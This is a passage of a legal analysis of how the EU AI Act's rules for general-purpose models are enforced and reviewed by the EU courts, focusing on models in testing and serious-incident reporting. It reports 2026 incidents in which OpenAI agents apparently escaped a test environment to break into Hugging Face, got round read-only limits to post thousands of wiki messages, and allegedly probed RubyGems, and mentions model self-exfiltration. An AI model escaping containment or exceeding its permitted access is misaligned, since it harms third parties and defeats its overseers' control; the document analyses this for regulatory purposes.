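*KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news report, said on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a fuller account that Euronews published five days later. According to that account, the AI Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, then asked about incidents during the summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing.

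It is unclear whether these were new letters. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the requests addressed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, almost the same list she gave in August. She may have been describing the August letters, whose recipients were now known, or the Office may have sent further questions about the incidents. Either way, the companies received a formal request despite their voluntary disclosures.

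By early December 2026 the Commission appears not to have fined any model provider or adopted a formal decision against one. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law. Three months is a short time for a procedure that involves collecting answers, possibly evaluating a model, and hearing the company's defence, so the absence of a fine is weak evidence that the Commission was satisfied with the replies.

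### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. That is roughly one person for each company that received copyright questions, although other parts of the Office can share the work. Since July, the Office has also had to supervise many AI systems built by the same companies that built the underlying models.

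The shortage matters least for information requests, because the companies do most of the work. Evaluations demand far more of the staff, who have to understand an unfamiliar model, run long tests and defend their results against a developer with many more specialists. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, and Mätzler reports that the Office now has a lead scientific adviser for testing. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but many of the people best qualified to test these models have worked for the companies that make them.

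Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. With so few evaluators, the Office will probably have to examine only a handful of models closely and rely on documents for the rest. This makes the Code and the guidelines matter more in practice, because comparing a company's measures with a published text takes much less work than testing its model. A developer that departs from them is easy to pick out for questioning, even if its model is safer than a competitor's.

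## How the Court of Justice decides what the Act means

A developer that disagrees with the Commission can ask the EU's judges to settle the question, and the judges do not have to defer to the guidelines or the Code. Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union gives the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) the task of ensuring that "the law is observed" in interpreting and applying the treaties. The CJEU consists of two courts, the Court of Justice and, below it, the General Court. No other court can overrule the Court of Justice on a question of EU law, so if it misread Article 55, the reading would stand until the Court reversed it or the Parliament and the Council amended the article.

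The Court cannot take up a question on its own initiative. A dispute about Chapter V can reach it in two main ways: a company challenges a Commission decision, or a national court asks for a preliminary ruling.

### A fined developer goes to court

Suppose the Commission imposes a €200 million fine on the developer with a turnover of €20 billion for testing its model only with its own staff. The developer receives the decision on 1 March 2027. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask the General Court to annul the decision. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misused its powers, or infringed the law, for example by misreading Article 55.

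The developer has two months to sue, plus ten days under the courts' procedural rules. If it loses, it has the same time to appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, as the CJEU press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) notes about a case discussed below.

| Step | Time limit or comparison | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sues in the General Court | Two months and ten days | 11 May 2027 at the latest |
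| General Court gives judgment | 26 months, as in *Zalando* | July 2029 |
| Losing side appeals | Two months and ten days | September 2029 |
| Court of Justice gives judgment | From 18 months after the appeal to the pace of *Google Android* | Spring 2031 to spring 2033 |

In recent years the average case has taken roughly a year and a half in each court, but the General Court's average includes trade mark disputes and cases it dismisses without a hearing. A challenge to a large Commission decision usually takes longer. Digital Policy Alert's *Filed lawsuit against the European Commission's designation of Zalando* records that the online fashion shop Zalando sued on 27 June 2023 and lost on 3 September 2025. Google's case took much longer. The Commission fined the company in July 2018 over its licensing of the Android phone operating system, and the General Court ruled in September 2022. The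 Court of Justice gave its judgment on 2 July 2026, according to CJEU's *Monthly Case-Law Digest July 2026* (2026).

Suing does not suspend the decision. The developer has to pay the €200 million or provide a bank guarantee, and gets its money back with interest if it wins. Deciding how to test its next model is a more serious problem. If it continues without outside evaluators, it risks a second fine, so it may have to follow the Commission's reading for four to six years, even if that reading turns out to be wrong.

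A company could ask the court to suspend the decision in the meantime, but such requests seldom succeed. In September 2023 the President of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed the order in March 2024.

Without waiting for a fine, a developer can challenge a decision that requires access to its model, blocks a release or designates the model as having systemic risk. It is less clear whether a developer can challenge a request for information. In competition law, a company can challenge a formal decision requiring documents but not a simple request. But Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for ignoring even a simple request from the AI Office, so a developer could argue that these requests are binding and therefore open to challenge.

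An answer from the Court of Justice can take years. Meta challenged the Commission's 2020 demands for internal documents. The General Court upheld the demands, and in March 2026 an Advocate General was still advising the Court of Justice on Meta's appeals, according to SCL's *Advocate General proposes appeal in abuse of dominance case should be dismissed* (2026).

A company that misses the deadline usually cannot challenge the decision later in other proceedings. In *TWD* (1994), the Court of Justice held that a company may not dispute the validity of a Commission decision in a national court if it could clearly have challenged the decision directly but did not.

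### How closely the judges look

The fined developer's case raises a legal question, whether Article 55 can ever require outside evaluators, and a technical one, whether this developer's own tests reflected the state of the art.

The judges decide the legal question for themselves. They may find the guidelines or the Code persuasive, but neither limits their review. If they conclude that Article 55 always leaves the choice of testers to the provider, they will annul the fine, however dangerous the model was.

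The EU courts are more restrained when they review complex technical assessments. In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusion. Judges do not replace the Commission's assessment with their own. In the example, the General Court would not run its own tests for dangerous capabilities, but it could ask whether the Commission's testers used the same version of the model as the public, whether they could reproduce their results, and whether the Commission answered the developer's objections.

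Judicial review can still be demanding. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, partly on the basis of an as-efficient-competitor test, the test at issue in *Post Danmark II*. In 2022 the General Court went through the Commission's calculations, found them flawed and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024.

Judges also pay close attention to procedure when they leave technical choices to the Commission. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import an electron microscope without paying customs duty. The Commission refused because it thought European manufacturers made an equivalent instrument. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid, partly because the experts who advised the Commission lacked the necessary scientific knowledge. The AI Office has reason to heed this precedent because its evaluation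 unit has only 36 people. If a developer could show that none of the Commission's evaluators understood its kind of model, it would have a good argument against the Commission's decision, even if the evaluators' conclusions were correct.

The judges have most freedom over the size of the fine. Article 101 gives them "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can change the amount without finding an error in the Commission's calculation. In the Android case, the General Court reduced the fine from €4.34 billion to about €4.1 billion. Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports that the Court of Justice confirmed the lower figure. Therefore, even if the judges reject the developer's reading of Article 55, the developer could still save a large sum by showing that the article was unclear when the developer chose its testers. Suing also carries a small risk, because the judges may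 increase the fine.

### Questions from national courts

Under Article 267, any national court can ask the Court of Justice what a provision of EU law means or whether an EU act is valid. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must ask. VATupdate's *AG Bobek's opinion on the duty of national courts of last instance* (2021) lists three exceptions, which apply when the answer could not affect the outcome, the Court has already settled the point, or the provision's meaning leaves no reasonable doubt. Lawyers can already argue about what much of Article 55 means, so the last exception would seldom apply.

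Since October 2024 the General Court has handled some of these requests, but only in listed fields such as value added tax and customs, as the CJEU's *Implementation of Article 50b of the Statute of the Court of Justice* (2025) explains. The AI Act is not on the list, so questions about it go to the Court of Justice.

National authorities do not enforce Chapter V, so a question about its meaning would most likely reach the Court of Justice through a private lawsuit. For example, a software company might sue a model provider in Germany for withholding technical information that Article 53 requires. If the German judge was unsure how much information the article requires, the judge could pause the case and ask the Court. The parties, the member states and the Commission could all submit their views, but the Court would decide, and its answer would bind the German judge.

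However, the Court answers a question only if the dispute depends on it. *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* is a Hungarian case about a press publisher's claim that Google's Gemini chatbot used its articles without permission. The Budapest Regional Court asked about both the chatbot's answers and the use of articles to train the underlying model. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to reject the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on this publisher's articles. He discussed training anyway to assist the judges, but his advice suggests that a small private lawsuit may not secure a general ruling on model development.

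### Can a developer attack the guidelines themselves?

Article 263 does not allow the judges to strike out a text without binding effects, so no one can use this quicker route to challenge a passage of the guidelines before the Commission has used it against anyone.

The leading case is *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P), which the Court of Justice decided in 2018. The Commission had recommended ways for member states to protect people who gamble online. Belgium thought the Commission had no power to do so and asked the EU courts to annul the recommendation. It argued that the text had legal effects because national courts must take recommendations into consideration under *Grimaldi*. Advocate General Bobek would have let the case proceed, because soft law can put real pressure on those it addresses. The Court disagreed and held that only an act intended to have binding legal effects can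 be challenged, and that the wording, content and context of this recommendation showed no such intention.

The Court would almost certainly treat the guidelines on general-purpose models the same way. They state that they do not bind providers, and they mostly explain terms already in the Act. The Commission's formal decision approving their content would make little difference, because the Court looks at what a text does rather than at its title.

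The Court makes an exception for texts that are guidance in name only. In 1997 it annulled a Commission communication on pension funds after France showed that the communication imposed new obligations on member states. France could sue more easily than a company could, because governments can challenge any binding act. A company has to show that an act addressed to others concerns it directly and, in most cases, individually. In *Nomad Stays Co v Council of the European Union* (2026), a company failed this test when it challenged new tax rules for platforms that offer short-term accommodation. A developer would face the same obstacle if it tried to have Article 55 annulled before the Commission had applied it.

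*FBF* (C-911/19), decided in 2021, allowed an indirect challenge to non-binding guidelines. The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers, and the French regulator announced that it would comply with them. A federation of French banks challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice about the guidelines. The Court held that no one could bring an action for annulment against them because they were not binding, but that a national court may ask it whether non-binding guidelines are valid. It then reviewed the guidelines and found that the Authority had stayed within the powers the legislators had given it.

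This indirect route is less useful to a model developer than to a bank. The French banking federation could challenge a national regulator's announcement, but the Commission applies Chapter V itself, so a developer would have to contest the guidelines' validity in a private lawsuit or wait for a Commission decision against it.

Once the developer has such a decision, it can use Article 277 of the treaty to challenge the general rules on which the decision is based. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), the General Court explained that the rule must be the basis of the decision or have a "direct legal connection" with it. A developer could therefore challenge the Commission's procedural regulation if the Commission used it to block a release. In the district-heating cartel case, the lower EU court even let a fined company use Article 277 to challenge the guidelines on fines. When guidelines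 only interpret the Act, the developer can usually make the simpler argument that the interpretation is wrong.

### Wording, context and purpose

The Court of Justice looks at a provision's wording, its context and the purpose of the law it belongs to. Szpunar's opinion applies the same method to the copyright exception for text and data mining, under the heading "Textual, contextual and purposive interpretation". Context includes the neighbouring articles, the annexes, the recitals and sometimes the drafting history. All the official language versions have equal authority, so a company cannot win by relying on a nuance found only in the English text.

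Judges often use recitals to choose between possible meanings, but in *Nilsson* (1998) the Court held that no one can rely on a preamble to depart from an act's provisions.

A pending case shows how the AI Act's wording and purpose can support different answers. In a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, an expert prepared a report for the Sofia District Court with software that may use AI. The court asked the Court of Justice whether the software is a high-risk AI system. Annex III covers systems "intended to be used by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* argues that the literal answer is no, because an expert is not a judicial authority. But recital 61 gives bias, error and opacity as reasons for the rule, and these risks are the same whether the judge or the expert runs the software.

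EU Law Radar points to *SCHUFA* (2023), a data protection case in which a credit agency calculated a score and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court treated the score as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because "decision" is a broad word that could include a score, while "judicial authority" is much harder to stretch to a court's expert. The Sofia court's best argument rests on the words "on their behalf".

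The same method gives a fairly good idea of how the fined developer's case would go. The wording of Article 55 leaves the choice of testers open, and the context (Annex XI and recital 114) favours the developer. The Act's purposes support both sides, because Article 1 lists both a high level of protection and support for innovation. The judges would probably reject a rule that every provider must use outside testers. If they accepted that "state of the art" sometimes requires outside testers, the case would depend on the Commission's technical evidence.

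### What judges did with the Digital Services Act

The EU courts have already reviewed Commission decisions under a similar law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA regulates online platforms and places extra duties, including a duty to assess systemic risks, on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As with Chapter V, a numerical threshold triggers the extra duties, and the Commission supervises the companies subject to them.

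In April 2023 the Commission designated Zalando as a very large platform. Zalando sells its own goods and lets other sellers use its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated that only about 30 million of them counted as platform users, based on the value of the other sellers' sales.

The General Court sided with the Commission, holding that users count if they are exposed to information from other sellers, whether or not they buy anything. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that recital 77 of the DSA supported this reading. Zalando could not separate the users who had seen that information from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count them all.

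Zalando also argued that the law was too uncertain, because the Commission had never adopted the delegated act that could have explained how to count users. According to A&L Goodbody, the General Court replied that rules must be clear and precise but need not remove all doubt, and that the company was responsible for choosing a reliable method. A model developer would therefore be unlikely to defeat a fine by arguing that "adequate" cybersecurity is too vague or that the Commission should have requested a standard first. It would also benefit from keeping records, since a company that modifies a model and cannot estimate the original training compute is in much the same position as Zalando was with its users.

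Pinsent Masons, another law firm, draws a different lesson. Zalando edited the other sellers' product descriptions and argued, relying on case law under an older directive, that this active role meant it was not an intermediary. The General Court did not carry that case law over to the DSA. The AI Act borrows many terms from product safety law, but a developer cannot assume they keep exactly the same meaning.

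Zalando has appealed the General Court's judgment. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds of appeal, including that the General Court reversed the burden of proof and undermined legal certainty. The Court of Justice may therefore still correct the points most useful to the Commission.

A week after *Zalando*, the Commission lost to Meta and TikTok in the General Court over the annual fee it charges very large platforms. The fee depends on a platform's number of users, and the Commission had set out its method for counting them in an annex to each company's fee decision. According to the CJEU press release *Digital Services Act* (2025), the court held that the method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee and belonged in a delegated act. It annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place for up to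 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

The two results are compatible. The Commission can enforce a threshold without first prescribing a method, but if it imposes a method that determines what companies owe, it has to use the legal form the legislators chose. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to calculate figures such as training compute for a model's technical documentation, but the Commission put its counting rules in an annex to the guidelines. If it used them to place a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider could argue that the rules belonged in a delegated act.

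The Commission would have a good answer, because Article 53(5) concerns documentation rather than classification, and the guidelines let providers choose their own estimation method. That answer would be weaker if officials treated every item in the annex as compulsory.

Amazon challenged the DSA itself, arguing that the extra duties violated its freedom to run its business and that a marketplace creates no "systemic" risk. The General Court accepted that the duties interfered with this freedom, because they can be expensive and require difficult technical solutions. It still dismissed the case, noting that legislators have broad discretion over political, economic and social choices. A developer arguing that Article 55 is too burdensome to be lawful would probably lose for the same reason. It would have a much better chance of showing that the Commission misread the article or used the wrong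 procedure.

### Cases on the AI Act so far

As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice appears not to have interpreted any provision of the AI Act. The Sofia District Court made the first request for an interpretation in November 2024. The telecoms company Yettel had sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer wanted to know how Yettel's system had calculated them, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). He relied on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The Official Journal of the European Union's notice *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a court may demand the source code.

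The case was poorly suited to a ruling because Article 86 did not yet apply and an ordinary phone bill is not an obvious product of a high-risk system. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, doubted that either this request or the one about the insurers' expert could succeed on the basis of Article 86. In July 2025, the Sofia court sent a further request in the dispute between Yettel and its customer. The Court of Justice rejected it as manifestly inadmissible in December 2025 for lack of sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

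The insurers' case may still be useful because the Sofia court also asked whether national judges can request an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before it applied and still have effects. The answers could matter to companies with high-risk systems, whose main duties start in December 2027, but would matter less to model providers, whose duties already apply. None of these cases concerns Chapter V.

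## Two disputed readings: models in testing and serious incidents

No court has ruled on Chapter V, so the Commission and developers are arguing over how to interpret it in official letters and in the press. Since the incidents of 2026, the most important questions have been whether Article 55 covers a model that its developer is still testing, and which accidents are "serious incidents" that a developer must report. Three incidents involving OpenAI's models raise both questions.

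In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office.

The other two incidents happened in May. Thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were allowed to read a wiki for German software developers but not to write on it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), they got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to gather tips for their task. Agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports OpenAI's reply that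 the agents had performed harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. News outlets disagree about whether it filed one on the hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, states that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. According to The Brussels Times, Regnier said only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He may have meant the report on the Hugging Face incident, in which case Euractiv would be right.

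| Source | Models in testing | Serious incidents | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Exempts testing before release, but covers risks from "the development" of a model | Four kinds of harm | Everyone it covers |
| Guidelines | Duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with pre-training | Apparently include cybersecurity breaches | The Commission, unless it justifies an exception |
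| Code | Signatories manage risks before and after release | The Act's definition, plus a deadline for cybersecurity breaches | Nobody by law, but signatories have promised to follow it |
| Court of Justice | No ruling | No ruling | A ruling would bind the Commission, developers and national courts |

### When the duties begin

The European Commission believes that a developer's duties start long before a model's release. It told Tech Policy Press that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pre-training is the main training run, which gives a model its general abilities. The Commission took the same position in its 2025 guidelines, where it treats this run as the start of a model's "lifecycle" and expects developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout it.

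The Act offers some support for this view. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and recital 114 calls for measures along the model's entire lifecycle. More specifically, under recital 115, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

Two other duties in Chapter V can clearly apply before release: notifying the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities and appointing a representative in the EU. Both rules use the word "provider" for a company that has not yet released the model, so it is hard to argue that a provider's duties can begin only at release.

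But the guidelines do not fully support the Commission's statement to Tech Policy Press. In another passage, the Commission says that a provider takes on the duties for systemic risk when its model meets one of the conditions in Article 51. A model at the start of pre-training has no high-impact capabilities and has used almost none of the 10²⁵ operations that trigger the presumption. Under this reading, the duties in Article 55 would begin partway through training. This would probably not help OpenAI, because a model that can break into Hugging Face is likely to have met one of the conditions already.

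Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, also thinks the Commission has the legal powers it needs. But the strongest powers he mentioned to Tech Policy Press were restricting and recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", so his remarks do not settle whether the Act covers a model still in testing.

As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI has also committed to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" (Commitment 9, in the edition published by the Future of Life Institute). This commitment begins as early in the lifecycle as the legal duty does under the Commission's reading, but breaking it would infringe the Act only if Article 55 also applied.

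### The argument from product law

Other lawyers point out that the AI Act mostly regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Tech Policy Press as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. In his view, using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions" on which experts have reached no clear consensus.

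Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Two provisions support Scannell. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Recital 25 explains that this includes product-oriented work. Article 3 goes further and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, this means that an unreleased model cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so Article 55 cannot apply to it. The European Commission quotes this exclusion in its guidelines, but its passage on the lifecycle does not explain how duties can apply to a model before it meets the definition.

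The literal reading excludes too much. If no unreleased model could be a general-purpose model, no developer would ever have to notify the Commission before release, and part of Article 52 would be pointless. Recital 97 suggests a narrower exclusion, for models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A model that employees also use for their ordinary work would not be excluded. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

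Even the narrower exclusion seems to cover the Hugging Face case, since a company that runs a cybersecurity evaluation on an unreleased model is testing it. The Commission therefore needs another argument, based either on the escape or on the model's connection to a model already on the market.

### What an escape changes

An unnamed Commission official took a more cautious position in comments to Euronews than the one in the guidelines. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, the Act "becomes enforceable". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

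Comparing an escaped AI agent to a leaked virus explains why the public should care, but it doesn't show that the AI Act applies. If a virus leaks, the authorities turn to the rules on laboratory safety, not the rules on selling medicines. Scannell argues that the Act is like the rules on selling medicines and that its drafters "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests.

The Commission could argue that the escape placed the model on the market. This argument is weak, because "making available" means supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by losing control of its agents. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service, the Act's term for the first use of an AI system.

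Gori compares the problem with product liability. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue in their defence that they did not willingly give up control of a product. He asks whether that should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. The second approach makes more sense as policy, but an accidental escape would still not count as a supply.

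A better argument is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents did act on a real company's computers. But Article 3 defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI meant to keep the evaluation inside a closed environment. The argument would be stronger if a developer deliberately gave its agents access to live websites during a test.

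The Commission could also argue that the break-in was not testing. Article 2(8) exempts testing as an activity, and an attack on another company is a consequence of a test that went wrong rather than part of it. This is probably the Commission's best argument, since the Court of Justice usually interprets exceptions narrowly.

The argument is much stronger for the duty to report incidents than for the duties to assess risks and secure a model, which a developer carries out in advance. If OpenAI had no legal duty to contain its model the day before the escape, the Commission can hardly fault it for failing to do so. The duty to report arises only after something has happened, and recital 115 expressly mentions incidents caused by development. A court could therefore hold that OpenAI had to report the break-in even if Article 55 did not regulate the test itself.

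Developers should not rely on the official's promise not to enforce during testing, because an anonymous remark to a journalist is not the precise assurance from an authorised source that *Kotnik* requires. The published guidelines do limit the Commission, but they contain the stricter view. The Commission is also already asking about containment. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Commissioner Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first information requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

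### Models related to one already on sale

The Commission has another argument that does not depend on the escape. In the guidelines, it treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether built before or after release. Suppose a developer sells a model, trains it further and tests the new version internally. On the Commission's reading, the new version counts as a model already on the market, so the exemption for testing before release no longer applies.

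This reading could bring many internal tests within Article 55, because developers often make several versions from one pre-training run. But if a version tested in 2026 came from the same pre-training run as a model released before 2 August 2025, its developer could also use this reading to argue that the version shares the older model's grace period. To reject that argument, the Commission would have to explain why the two versions count as the same model under Article 55 but not for the grace period.

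If a developer tests a wholly new model, the courts have to reconcile Article 2(8) with the word "development" in Article 55. One way would be to start the duties when the developer places the model on the market, but require it to show that it had assessed and mitigated the risks that arose during development, including any escape. Before then, the developer would have only the duties that the Act expressly imposes at that stage, such as notification.

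This reading gives both provisions some effect, but a developer could avoid Article 55 by using its most dangerous model only internally. The Commission would object that a model can escape human control before anyone buys it, so applying the rules only after release would defeat their purpose. This objection is serious, and it has support in recital 97, under which models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But under *Nilsson* a recital cannot override an article, and the legislators chose to exempt testing. The Commission is therefore more likely to win a dispute about a model that later reaches the market, or that shares a pre-training run with one that has, than a dispute about a model that never leaves the laboratory.

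### What counts as a serious incident

Even if Article 55 covers models in testing, a developer has to report only "serious incidents". Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" with one of these results, whether direct or indirect:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
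- an infringement of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 uses this definition for high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 applies it unchanged to models. A very strict reading could limit serious incidents to systems, but that would leave the reporting duty in Article 55 without effect, and recital 115 clearly provides for serious incidents caused by models. The distinction makes little difference in the three OpenAI cases, because an agent combines a model with other software and tools and is itself an AI system.

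A bigger problem is that the definition depends on the result. An agent that attacks a hospital's network for a week without getting in has not caused a serious incident, but one that deletes patient records by mistake might have, if this seriously harms a patient. Regulators could learn more about loss of control from the first case, but the Act requires a report only in the second.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the definition of a serious incident in detail, but it covers the reporting duty for high-risk systems and does not deal with Article 55. Model developers can still use it as a sign of how the Commission understands the shared definition, although under *Dansk Rørindustri* a company cannot rely on a draft. Judges also have reason to be cautious about stretching the definition to cover more accidents with advanced models, because this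 might increase the number of reports that makers of high-risk systems such as recruitment software have to file.

### The Code's deadlines

Measure 9.3 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for a signatory's first report, which depend on what its model led to:

| Result | First report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
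| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The deadline for the first report runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The Code allows a later first report only in exceptional circumstances. A signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

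Developers that have not signed the Code have no fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the Commission has published a template for their reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the template, published on 4 November 2025, covers the information listed in Commitment 9. A company that refused to sign the Code would therefore still fill in a form based on the Code. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident, so officials may depend heavily on the developer's account.

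The Code's deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days match those in Article 73 for comparable harms from high-risk systems. The Code adds a five-day deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Self-exfiltration is when a model copies itself off its developer's servers.

It is unclear whether this deadline makes every serious breach reportable. On a broad reading it does, because the deadline would otherwise not apply to most hacks. The Code's preamble supports this reading, since signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of controlling systemic risk.

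On a narrow reading, the breach must also cause one of the harms in Article 3(49), and the Code only shortens the reporting deadline. A hack that caused serious harm to property would then have to be reported within five days instead of fifteen. The glossary supports this reading because it provides that the Act's definitions "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation of a term in the Code. This reading is better because the glossary specifically addresses conflicts over defined terms, whereas the preamble gives only a general approach.

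The Commission seems to take the broader view. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but notes that this guidance is not binding. The guidance matters more for signatories such as OpenAI, which have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. Signatories could reply that adding a fifth harm to a list of four goes beyond interpretation. A court that wanted to include more hacks could more easily hold that compromising a computer system counts as harm to property.

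### Hugging Face, RubyGems and the wiki

| Incident | Harm listed in Article 3(49)? | Serious cybersecurity breach? | Reported to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| RubyGems | None known | Unproven | No |
| German wiki | None obvious | Doubtful | Accounts conflict, but probably not |

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta, however, say it "remains unclear" whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because the attack arguably caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

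The best arguments for a duty to report are based on harm to property and infringement of fundamental rights. Hugging Face's computers are its property, and repairing a compromised system can be expensive, although the Act doesn't specify whether cost alone makes harm "serious". If the agents had obtained personal data, the incident might also have involved an infringement of EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Both arguments depend on what the agents reached after they broke in. If the same model escaped again and used the same technique on a server that held nothing sensitive and was easy to restore, its developer might have no duty to report it.

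Bastians and Herbosch's distinction between this incident and future ones follows from a definition based on results. The distinction is also a good reason to change that definition, because whether regulators hear about a dangerous failure can depend on luck.

OpenAI's decision to report the Hugging Face incident does not prove that the law required it to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code's signatories recognise that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A company that is unsure can therefore report without conceding that it had to. Hennis was writing about the wiki incident, assuming that OpenAI had reported it, and found that it did not clearly fit any part of the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and messages on a dormant wiki are far from serious harm to property.

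It is harder to say whether the five-day deadline applies to the wiki incident. The agents got around a security restriction and wrote on a site they were only allowed to read. That is a breach in the ordinary sense, but it would be hard to call it serious because the site was so little used. The number of agents involved makes the incident an alarming sign of lost control, but that is separate from how much harm it caused.

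The RubyGems case depends largely on whether the researchers are right. If the agents only fetched public information, there was no breach. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, they attempted an attack, but that is still not a breach in the usual sense. Soares describes the missing report as "required under the AI Act", but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

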